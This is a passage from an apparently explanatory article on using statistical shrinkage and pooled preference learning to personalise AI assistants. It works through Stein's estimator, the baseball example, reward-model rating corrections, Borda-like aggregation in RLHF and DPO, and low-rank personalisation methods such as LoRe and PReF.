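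| True level | Distance from average | Default | Own average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 125 |
| 80 | 30 | 900 | 100 | 250 |

The blend is more accurate than the person's own average for anyone within about 17 points of the population average, which is about 92% of people. For someone who really wants 80, the blend has two and a half times the error of their own average, but it is still far better than the population average. The population average beats the blend for people within about 6 points of it, or 44% of users. The blend is best overall because it is never terribly wrong about people near the population average, and few people are far from it.

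Users whose four answers average 80 typically want 65, so 65 is the right estimate for them as a group. Users who truly want 80 are a different group, but their estimates also average 65, which is 15 points too low. The assistant sees only the answers, so it can't tell which of the users averaging 80 are the few who actually want 80.

More answers reduce this harm but spread it to more people. The blend beats a person's own average when $d^2$ is less than $2T + V$. With 16 answers, that covers people within 15 points of the population average, or 87% of users, and the share never falls below 84% however many answers they give. For the person who wants 80, the blend's error is 52 after 16 answers, compared with 25 for their own average. After 36 answers, the errors are 18 and 11.

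### Stein's surprise

So far the case for shrinkage has rested on knowing how preferences vary across the population. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, found that shrinkage helps even without that knowledge. Suppose you have one noisy measurement of each of several unknown numbers. Stein proved that if there are at least three numbers, some rule has a lower total expected squared error than using each measurement as it stands, whatever the true numbers are. No such rule exists for one or two numbers.

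James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a formula for such a rule in 1961. In the version that shrinks toward the group's own average, which needs at least four people, the estimate for person $i$ is

$$m + \left(1 - \frac{(N-3)V}{S}\right)(x_i - m)$$

where $x_i$ is the person's own average, $m$ is the average across all $N$ people, and $S$ is the sum of the squared distances between them and $m$.

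Noise makes measurements more spread out than the true values, so the highest ones tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Moving every estimate toward the average corrects this. We can also use the spread to work out how far to move them. Suppose the four-answer averages of a thousand users have a variance of 200. Noise accounts for 100 of that, so about 100 must come from real differences between people, and the formula gives a weight of about ½. This matches the earlier result without requiring $T$ in advance.

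This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the starting assumption from the data. It is slightly less accurate than using the correct weight. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with 20 people where $T$ and $V$ are equal. Taking each measurement at face value gives a total error of 20, shrinking with the correct weight gives 10, and shrinking with an estimated weight gives 11.5. A company with millions of users would lose almost no accuracy by estimating the weight.

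Stein's guarantee covers only the total error. He points out that if you care about just one of the numbers, the others can't help you estimate it, so an improvement in the total must come with worse estimates for some individuals. In the extreme case he describes, one person differs greatly from a large group of identical people, and about half of the remaining error falls on that person. Stein notes that this may be "intolerable" for some purposes. He also suggests that shrinkage may offer little or no improvement if you judge a rule by its largest error.

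James and Stein stated that the result also holds for some measures that give very large errors less weight than squaring does, and that the noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. Some statisticians had suspected that the result depended on squaring the errors, which lets a few enormous ones dominate. The result also depends on adding everyone's errors together, and this is harder to avoid because it is a judgement about fairness as well as statistics.

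### The baseball test

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that end in a hit) from his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. Using the early averages unchanged gave a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale that equalises the noise. Shrinking them cut the error to 5.01 and gave a closer prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

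Efron and Morris deliberately included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente. He started the season at .400, and the method lowered his prediction to .290. He then hit .346, so the prediction was too low by about as much as his early average was too high. Thurman Munson started badly, at .178. The method raised his prediction to .244, and he hit .316.

*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* describes a simulation of a thousand seasons, because one season can't show whose estimates shrinkage makes worse in the long run. The simulation treats each player's later average as his true ability and gives him 90 attempts per season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 39%, but it increased the error for four players, the two best and the two worst. Clemente's typical error rose from .049 to .077, and all thousand of his shrunken estimates were below his true ability.

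A baseball fan would have known that Clemente had been a star for years and wouldn't have averaged him with 17 ordinary hitters. The next section discusses which people belong in the average. The simulation also shows why a low total error isn't enough. The chapter notes that nobody cares much about old batting averages, but the stakes would be higher if the 18 players were cancer drugs.

### Limiting the pull on unusual people

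Efron and Morris had earlier proposed a compromise for people far from the average. Their limited-translation rule shrinks each person's estimate toward the average as usual but caps how far it can move from that person's own data.

In the detail example, a cap of one standard deviation of the user's average would be 10 points, so the new user's estimate could fall from 80 to no lower than 70. A user who averages 60 would still get an estimate of 55, because that is a move of only 5 points. The cap changes the estimate for the 16% of users whose four answers average more than 20 points from 50.

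If preferences follow the bell curve, the cap raises the average squared error from 50 to about 53. For someone who truly wants 80, it lowers the error from 250 to about 178. The cap also protects against a wrong assumption about the population. If far more people want 80 than the bell curve predicts, an estimate of 65 is too low for this user.

In the baseball data, Efron and Morris calculated that shrinkage could multiply the expected squared error for a single player by as much as 4.60. Capping how far shrinkage could move each estimate lowered this to 1.52 and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error. A slightly looser cap of one standard deviation would have predicted .334 for Clemente, much closer to his later .346. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, another textbook chapter, that version loses only about 10% of the advantage.

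The cap made the estimate less accurate for Munson, who had the largest error in the original data. His early slump was a poor guide to his ability, and the cap kept his estimate closer to the misleading .178. A cap limits the pull on unusual data, whether it comes from an unusual person or from unusual luck. Designers who use one choose to over-personalise some ordinary people so that the system under-personalises fewer unusual ones.

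### When one error costs more

Squared error penalises a response that is 10 points too long as much as one that is 10 points too short, but a user on a phone might mind excess detail much more than missing detail.

After four answers, the assistant's best estimate is 65, with a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose each point of excess detail is three times as bad as each missing point. The best setting is then about 60, which has a 25% chance of being too high and a 75% chance of being too low. If missing detail is three times as bad, the best setting is about 70. Because this user's answers are above the average, the assistant should stay closer to the default in the first case and move further from it in the second.

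This adjustment shrinks as evidence accumulates. After 36 answers averaging 80, the estimate is 77. Weighting excess detail three times as heavily then lowers the setting by 2 points instead of 5.

It's better for the assistant to adjust its action to the setting than to change its estimate of what the user prefers. It can keep 65 as its estimate and choose 60 on a phone and 70 in a written report. If it stored 60 as the user's preference, it would carry an adjustment meant for phones into every other setting.

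The harm from each kind of mistake matters even more when the choice is all-or-nothing. Say an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a user is a pharmacist who doesn't need dosage warnings. An unnecessary warning does 1 unit of harm, and leaving out a necessary one does 50. Omitting the warning has an expected harm of $0.2 \times 50 = 10$, while including it has an expected harm of only $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The assistant should keep the warning until it is more than 98% sure that the user doesn't need it.

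For the screen-reader user, by contrast, wrongly keeping the default does more harm than wrongly departing from it. Plain text might do 1 unit of harm to a sighted user, while a table that software can't read aloud does 20 units to the screen-reader user. The assistant should then switch to plain text as soon as it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the user needs it. The confidence an AI needs before it personalises therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and weak evidence can justify a large departure from the default when an unnecessary departure would do little harm and a missed one would do a lot.

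### Does shrinkage work on ratings of AI?

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, applied shrinkage to the ratings in PRISM to predict the exact rating each person would give a response. It used 1,394 participants with at least six ratings each, and a reward model trained on everyone's preferences together.

People use a rating scale differently. One person gives most responses 80 and another gives the same responses 60. One spreads scores from 5 to 95 and another stays between 50 and 70. Raj represents this with a straight line for each person:

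$$\text{rating} = \text{slope} \times \text{reward model's score} + \text{offset}$$

The offset measures how generously a person rates, and the slope measures how strongly their ratings respond to what the reward model considers better. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate line to each person's ratings.
2. Estimate how much noise there is in each person's slope and offset. People with few ratings have noisier lines.
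3. Measure how much the slopes vary between people and subtract the average noise, which leaves an estimate of $T$. If the result is negative, set it to zero. Do the same for the offsets.
4. Pull each slope and offset toward the population value with the weight $T/(T+V)$.

The correction takes little compute because it doesn't change the reward model. Raj tested it by hiding some of each person's ratings and predicting them from the rest.

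| Method | Typical error, in rating points | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores, uncorrected | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement over the shared line comes from using separate lines. Shrinkage then lowers the error by another 1.7%. The theory predicts about this much, because PRISM has around 46 ratings per person. Putting Raj's variance estimates into the formula gives a weight of about $n/(n+4.8)$ for the offset, close to the $n/(n+4)$ in the detail example. With 46 ratings the weight is 0.91, which leaves only 0.09 for the population average.

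Shrinkage mattered more for new users, as expected. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, whereas shrunken lines beat it from five ratings on. But with about three ratings, the shrunken lines did worse than the shared one. With the correct $T$ and $V$, blending can't do worse than the default on average, even after a single answer, so something in the estimates must be wrong when data are this scarce. One possible reason is that three ratings are barely enough to fit a line, let alone judge how noisy it is. Raj recommends using the shared line until a person has given five ratings.

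The gains were smaller in stricter tests. When Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, the improvement over the shared line was 7.55%. It was 5.88% when the hidden ratings came from a conversation the method had not seen. Ratings from one conversation probably share a topic and a mood, so hiding a few at random makes the task easier than it would be in real use. In the strictest test, P-GenRM, which also learns from groups of similar users, did better, with an 8.13% improvement.

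### Generosity is not taste

Correcting only the offsets gave a 7.46% improvement on PRISM, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes and 8.58% for the full method. The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the responses. So most of the improvement comes from learning that some people are generous raters and others are harsh.

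People differ in how they use the rating scale, but this reveals little about what they want. Adding 15 points to all of a generous person's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive slope, doesn't change which response they like best. Raj proves that correcting for these differences leaves each person's ranking of responses unchanged as long as their slope is positive, which was true for all but one of the 1,394 people. The corrected and uncorrected scores both identified the preferred response 68.34% of the time. A chatbot that shows each user the highest-scoring response would therefore show almost the same responses with or without the correction.

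The correction can still help when the size of a score matters. A 60 from a harsh rater may reflect a more favourable opinion than a 75 from a generous one, and a system that compares people needs to account for that. The gaps between scores also affect training. Raj reports that the corrected scores improved the average Bradley-Terry loss, which measures how well the model's probabilities match people's choices, by 5.7%. The median improvement was close to zero, so a small number of cases produced most of the gain. Raj attributes the gain to people with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when you subtract one of a person's scores from another, so the slopes seem a more likely source.

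In a further experiment, Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. Accuracy on people who were not in the training data rose by 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for another. This effect is larger than any in the main results, but it comes from a better shared model, so it doesn't show that the system learned what any particular person wanted.

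### Were unusual raters the ones who lost?

The method predicted 71.9% of people more accurately than the shared line did, and 28.1% less accurately. Raj presents this as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which works well overall but badly for the rare person who is truly extreme, and recommends checking the effect on minority raters.

The check is a good idea, but the 28.1% can't measure that harm, because the comparison is with the shared line, which treats everybody as average and is even worse for extreme people. In the detail example, the users who did better under the default than under the blend were those within 6 points of the average. Many of the 392 people who did worse are probably fairly ordinary raters whose own data pulled their line in the wrong direction.

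To see whether shrinkage harms unusual people, we can compare it with their own unshrunken lines. Shrinkage was more accurate for 77.3% of all people. In theory, the remaining 22.7% should include many of the most unusual raters, but Raj doesn't break this group down by how far each person was from the average.

### Where the method failed

The result was fairly consistent with human raters and numerical scales. Raj tested three reward models on both PRISM and the harm ratings in PluriHarms, and the error fell in all six combinations. In the main test on PluriHarms, the improvement was 9.66%. However, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions on PluriHarms worse, so the breakdown between offsets and slopes found on PRISM may not apply to other datasets.

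The largest failures came from a different kind of test, which treated five quality scores, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters, and used reward models trained to predict coherence. The method reduced the error by 42% with the base model Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The reward models built on Llama and Yi gave nearly the same score to everything, which may be why the correction failed. The test involved no individual people, so its results are weak evidence about personalisation, but they are a reason to check that a reward model's scores vary before correcting them.

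The failure on MultiPref is more relevant. People in that dataset compare responses on a five-point scale instead of rating them out of 100. Raj's formula uses a small pilot sample to predict how much shrinkage will help. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets, but on MultiPref it predicted a 17.96% improvement and the actual improvement was 0.47%. Raj attributes this error to the method's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which a five-point scale doesn't provide. Many chatbots collect even coarser feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, and would need a version of the method designed for it.

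## What is the population average, and whom does it fit badly?

The detail example took the population average of 50 as given. That average is easy to calculate when people state the level they want. But most feedback on language models comes as choices between two responses, and a pooled model trained on choices learns something closer to the result of an election than the average of what people want. A large group with a mild preference can outvote a smaller group with much more at stake.

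### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 2 units and 40% prefer response B by 4. The average advantage of A is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$$

so B is better by 0.4 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A by 2 picks it 88% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 4 picks A only 2% of the time. The share of all choices that go to A is therefore

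$$0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.02 \approx 0.54$$

A pooled model trained on these choices gives A the higher score, because people pick A 54% of the time. People who prefer B by 4 already pick it 98% of the time, so if they cared ten times as much, that figure would rise by only 2 percentage points.

More careful answers would make the problem worse. A would win by 60% to 40% if nobody made mistakes. If people were less reliable, with a rationality factor of 0.5 instead of 1, A's share would fall to 49% and the pooled model would correctly favour B. People make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes are evidence of how much they care.

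*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most customers are better off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. Mentioning it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average, but only 42% of their noisy answers would favour it.

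Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's answers but that the reward model never receives. In this case, the hidden context is family income.

Mean utility has its own problems as a target. Averaging utilities requires one person's 4 units to be comparable with another's 2, and choices alone can't establish that, as the example of Ana and Ben showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a company that wants to follow the majority should choose to do so deliberately, and most developers who train a pooled model haven't made that choice.

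### Pooled training works like an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. For an AI, a response's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

With only two responses, the one people choose more often has the higher Borda count. With three or more, a compromise that few people want can come first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups and three lengths of summary. The last row, calculated from the paper's numbers, gives each length's average chance of beating the other two.

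| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of winning | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average value but wins the election. The margin is tiny because people in the example often choose the summary they like less. If they always chose the one they valued more, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons.

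The result also depends on which responses people compare. In another of their examples, half the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. It ranks highest when the third response makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, but the first response ranks highest when that share is 4%. People's opinions are the same in both cases, and nobody prefers the third response to both of the others. Shirali and colleagues stress that this happens even with unlimited data.

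They prove these results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Switching from standard RLHF to DPO therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Borda elections also give voters a reason to lie. Someone in group 1 who wants long summaries could vote for short over medium, even though they like medium better, because this lowers the score of medium, the main rival to long. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI responses have the same incentive.

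### Why more answers can't recover the mean

If everybody in a second population preferred A by 0.14 units, A would win 54% of their choices too. The average in this population favours A, whereas the original average favoured B, but the two datasets look the same. No method can therefore give the right answer for both populations from anonymous choices, however many it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for people who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any smooth relationship between preferences and choices. One of their proofs multiplies the strength of everyone's preferences and adds enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. As they add more indifferent people, the answers look more like coin flips and the information about the average disappears.

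Pooled training ranks responses correctly in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, it does so if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. For example, tastes could vary in a bell curve of the same width around each response's average. The condition fails when a response matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else, as information about the Pell Grant does.

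### What the repairs need

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a small change to training. It first shows that, when the differences between responses follow a bell curve, standard training produces a weighted average of people's preferences. The weight is largest for people whose choices vary most, so people who know exactly what they want count least. In the 60/40 example, the variance of a single choice is about six times as large for someone who mildly prefers A as for someone who strongly prefers B.

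The sign estimator replaces the usual training objective with one that scores the model only on whether it picks the same response as the person. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the mean ranking if preferences are symmetric around the mean, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount.

The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and judged 43,834 pairs of responses. Standard training mispredicted the simulated people's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The simulated preferences weren't symmetric, so the estimator can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. However, one language model played all 200 people, and two of them typically differed by only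 about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to choose a given response. Real people may disagree more, and in other ways.

The sign estimator would still choose A in the 60/40 example, because A wins more than half the choices. The gaps in that population are +2 and −4, which are not symmetric around their mean of −0.4. The method therefore can't repair the case that most needs it, where a minority with strong preferences faces a majority with mild ones.

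Shirali and colleagues instead ask what a developer could do with more information about who gave each answer. With two answers from the same person, a system can begin to estimate how much people differ and use that estimate to correct DPO approximately. If every type of user answers every question, there is a consistent method, meaning one that reaches the right policy with enough data, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree.

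The 60/40 example shows why agreement is informative and why relying on it takes a lot of data. Suppose each panel has five people, three who prefer A by 2 units and two who prefer B by 4. Unanimous panels choose B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a total advantage of 2 units for B, or 0.4 per person, the correct mean. But only about 1 panel in 540 is unanimous, so the method would discard nearly all the data.

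Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent method of this direct kind can use the discarded comparisons. To use all the data and reach the right answer, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the results, which takes more training and storage. The developer also has to know who gave each answer. A developer with enough information to calculate a fair average already has much of what personalising requires.

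Ratings are another possible solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's utilities by least squares recovers their mean, so B would win by 0.4 if people could report their utilities accurately. But everyone would have to use the scale in the same way, and in PRISM some raters were generous and others harsh. People could also gain influence by exaggerating.

Even so, Ali, Zhao and colleagues found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that keeping the strength of people's answers helped. When they trained models on five-point toxicity ratings, averaging each response's ratings reduced the toxicity of the models' output about 45% more than taking a majority vote. Training only on responses on which all raters agreed gave about a sixth of the reduction from using every rating.

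If a developer can't recover the mean, it may still help to know where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of one. In their dataset, some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the data didn't show which criterion each person had used. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Using these low scores protects people who would strongly object to a response, but it also comes close to letting them veto it.

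### When the average suits nobody

So far, "average" has meant the response with the highest average value. The 50 in the detail example is instead the average of the levels people want, and it can be a poor choice for a different reason.

Suppose half the population wants a level of 20 and half wants 80. The average is 50, which is 30 points off for everybody. Whether 50 is a sensible default depends on how harm grows with the error. If harm grows with the square of the error, 50 is the best single setting, with an average squared error of 900 compared with 1,800 for 80. But if a response is useful only within 10 points of what someone wants, 50 helps nobody and 80 helps half the population. Medium summaries failed for a similar reason, since going halfway gave groups 1 and 2 much less than half of what they wanted.

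The shrinkage rule also fails when users form two clusters. Say a new user gives one answer of 60, with the usual noise of 20. Ordinary shrinkage moves the estimate down toward 50, where there are no users. But 60 is one standard deviation from 80 and two from 20, so there is an 82% chance that this user wants 80. The assistant should move its estimate up, away from the average.

Even without clusters, an average over several traits can fit hardly anyone on all of them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that someone may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at the same time, so the average fits them poorly on all three. If 60% of people share the majority preference on each trait, and the traits are independent, a default that follows the majority on every trait fully matches only 22% of people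 with three traits and 0.6% with ten.

### The average of whom?

Efron and Morris would have forecast Roberto Clemente's batting better if they had averaged him with other star hitters. An AI company also has to choose a reference group for every user, and it often does so by accident, because the group is whoever supplied the ratings.

Suppose the user whose four answers average 80 is a lawyer. If lawyers want an average level of 65 and vary as much as everyone else, her estimate rises from 65 to 72.5. If lawyers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 6 instead of 10, the estimate is 69, because the group average gets more weight when the group varies less.

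Using the same group would give a worse estimate for a lawyer who likes short answers. If her four answers average 40, starting from the general population gives an estimate of 45, while starting from the tighter group of lawyers gives 58. The assistant would override her answers because of her profession. Using a more specific group improves estimates for people who resemble it but makes them worse for those who don't.

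Ali and colleagues tested how much a model is affected by which group's feedback it is trained on. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men were less likely than women to call a response toxic, and conservative and Black participants tended to rate responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from each group.

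The versions differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Women's feedback produced less toxic responses than men's. Feedback from liberal and White participants produced responses that scored higher on emotional awareness than feedback from conservative and Black participants. One possible reason is that feedback from people who found the original responses emotionally aware changed the models less.

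These scores don't show which version served its own group better, because GPT-4o-mini assigned them and has its own default. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might score lower and still suit Black users well.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each of the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An average for women or for conservatives therefore has many of the same problems as an average for everyone.

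### Grouping people by what they value

A system can group people by how they judge instead of by who they are. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model then used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings.

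A person's past ratings were generally the best guide to their future ones. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographic details usually added little, but on OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinions, they predicted answers better than value profiles did, mainly because the demographics included political affiliation.

The researchers formed clusters by searching 100 profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings, assigning each person to the profile that fitted them best. They compared these clusters with the most predictive single demographic question in each dataset.

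| Dataset | What people judged | Best demographic grouping | Profile clusters that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Toxicity | Country | 2 |
| Hate-speech ratings | Hate speech | Religiosity | 4 |
| OpinionQA | Political questions | Ideology | 4 |

In OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched political leanings, with one made up almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. In DICES, they cut across every demographic group. Two people of the same age, country and ethnicity could differ sharply in how easily a remark offended them, a difference no demographic average would have shown.

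The comparison favours value profiles in one respect, because the system needs some of a person's own ratings to place them in a cluster, while a demographic grouping needs only details from a form. During a cold start, the assistant may know a user's country but not their tolerance for rude jokes. A demographic average could then be a better starting point than the average for the whole population.

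The clusters also don't prove that people fall into separate camps. In DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the useful information about raters, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters may fall into a few types. But splitting a bell curve at its middle captures 64% of its variance. Although this measure differs from theirs, the example shows that two groups can summarise a population well even when most people are near the boundary between them. The two DICES profiles differ in sensitivity to toxicity, which could easily be a matter of degree.

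### What staying at the average costs

A reward model with no information about a user can still pick the right response for them fairly often. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often, using questions from 2,830 users and a list of what each user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those needs and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passed if it scored the first response higher.

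Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development, but it still chose the wrong response for about one user in four. Most other models scored between 60% and 75%, where guessing would give 50%.

In the main test the models received no information about users, so it would be unfair to read this result as a failure to understand them. It measures how far a general idea of quality goes without knowledge of personal needs. The result may overstate even that, because a model could have earned some of its points by noticing differences in general helpfulness. Human raters gave the unsuitable responses between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness, compared with about 4.9 for the suitable ones.

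When Ma and colleagues added users' past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely needs. The default is therefore hard to outperform without a method for interpreting what a user has said.

Users can't show that they want something unusual if every option is close to the average. The Community Alignment study by Zhang and colleagues compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the models' responses covered a much narrower range of preferences than the people's did. In the detail example, suppose an assistant offers four drafts with detail levels from 45 to 55. The user who wants 80 will pick 55, and so will someone who wants 60. More choices among these drafts would not separate the two users, but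 adding a draft at 80 might.

In other cases, the average answer is unsafe for a particular person. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most adults with back pain, but it can harm someone with kidney disease. A reviewer who sees only the question and the answer would probably approve, as would most users, because the response itself contains no error. If the advice is dangerous for 1 user in 50, it will still get high pooled ratings, but as with the dosage warning, suiting 98% of people isn't good enough. A test that leaves out the user's circumstances will miss the danger.

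A shared default may also harm society by making people's views more alike. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which people who used language models heavily wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That result fits this concern, but developers also deliberately train chatbots to be even-handed, so averaged preferences may not be the cause.

### Should everyone get the same default?

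Gârbacea argues that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. On this view, personalisation gives users with unusual preferences better service without making it worse for anyone else. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark that gives models a user's history, and also argues that users' satisfaction is weak evidence for the current approach, because they have never tried a system that fits them better.

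The claim that nobody loses holds only if the system infers people's values correctly. An assistant that takes one noisy answer at face value mostly harms ordinary users whom the default already suited. Gârbacea accepts that preferences can be unstable and proposes that systems track which ones last and act cautiously when unsure, which in effect means staying near the default until the evidence is good.

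There are arguments for a common default besides accuracy. Gârbacea presents, and then responds to, the argument that giving everyone a different system makes it harder to audit the systems, treat people consistently and hold a company responsible. When a thousand people get the same answer, one of them can notice a mistake and warn the rest. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and that it is unavoidable when the system can't identify which type of user it is serving.

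Gârbacea replies that this is a false choice, since a system can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety. This reply answers the worry about standards better than the worry about auditing. An auditor would have to test many versions of the system instead of one, and a change of emphasis can matter as much as a change of fact. A college chatbot that mentioned the Pell Grant only in the last paragraph for some students would still be accurate, but some of them would stop reading before then and miss it.

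A system that personalises still has to choose an average, because every new user starts from one. For the college chatbot, that choice matters most in the first conversation, when the chatbot doesn't yet have the student's family income and the student may not know that the grant exists. A default based on votes would leave the grant out, while one based on average benefit would mention it to everyone, so most students would read one sentence they don't need.

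## Can other people's answers help an AI learn one person?

Shrinkage uses other people's answers only to choose a starting point for a new user. Those answers can also show how people tend to differ. If thousands of users disagree mainly about detail and warmth, an assistant only needs to learn how much of each a new user wants, which might take just a few comparisons. Several research groups have built systems on this idea and report large gains, mostly with simulated users. A later test on real people's choices found no measurable benefit from the personal part of the model.

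### Learning the directions in which people differ

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, score response $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $u$ with the formula

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)\, V\, w_u$$

- $e(x, y)$ is a long list of numbers, often thousands, that a language model produces to summarise the prompt and the response.
- $V$ turns that list into a handful of scores, one for each shared direction. It is the same for everybody.
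- $w_u$ is the user's own short list of weights, one for each direction.

Suppose $V$ produces two scores, for detail and warmth. Response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and response B scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth. Mei puts a weight of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on warmth, so A is worth 2.6 to her and B is worth 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks A 80% of the time. Omar has the opposite weights, which make A worth 1.4 and B worth 1.8, so he picks A 40% of the time.

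Training adjusts $V$ and everyone's weights together to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so nobody has to specify in advance that people differ in how much they like detail and warmth. When a new user arrives, the system keeps $V$ fixed and fits only that person's weights, which in this example means learning two numbers instead of thousands. Recommender systems have long used the same method to predict a person's taste from a few ratings.

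A few answers can still be misleading. LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, but its rule for fitting a new user doesn't pull those weights toward the average. If a newcomer picks A over B once, the best-fitting weights put everything on detail and nothing on warmth, even though they rest on a single noisy answer.

### Tests with simulated users

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula in a method called PReF, and compares it with a pooled model and with a separate model for each user. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as liking long or short responses. The other dataset used prompts and responses from PRISM. PReF requires different users to judge the same responses, which PRISM participants didn't do,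 so the researchers had language models supply the missing judgements.

With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat the pooled model by 10% to 15% on a standard measure of how well scores predict choices. The separate models needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. Using more than six shared directions helped little when each user gave 40 answers.

PReF also did well against two other ways of representing users. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) turns a user's answers into a code that the reward model takes as input, and PAL scores a response by how close it is to a user's ideal point. The table shows how often the simulated users' judge preferred each method's responses to unpersonalised ones.

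| Answers from a new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

These users suit the method unusually well. The researchers built their tastes to vary along seven attributes, so the method had a few shared directions to find. Real people's tastes may not have such a simple structure.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study in which 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned from each volunteer's first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But no volunteer compared responses personalised for them with responses personalised for someone else, so the study would have given the same result if most volunteers shared a preference that GPT-4o's usual responses didn't meet.

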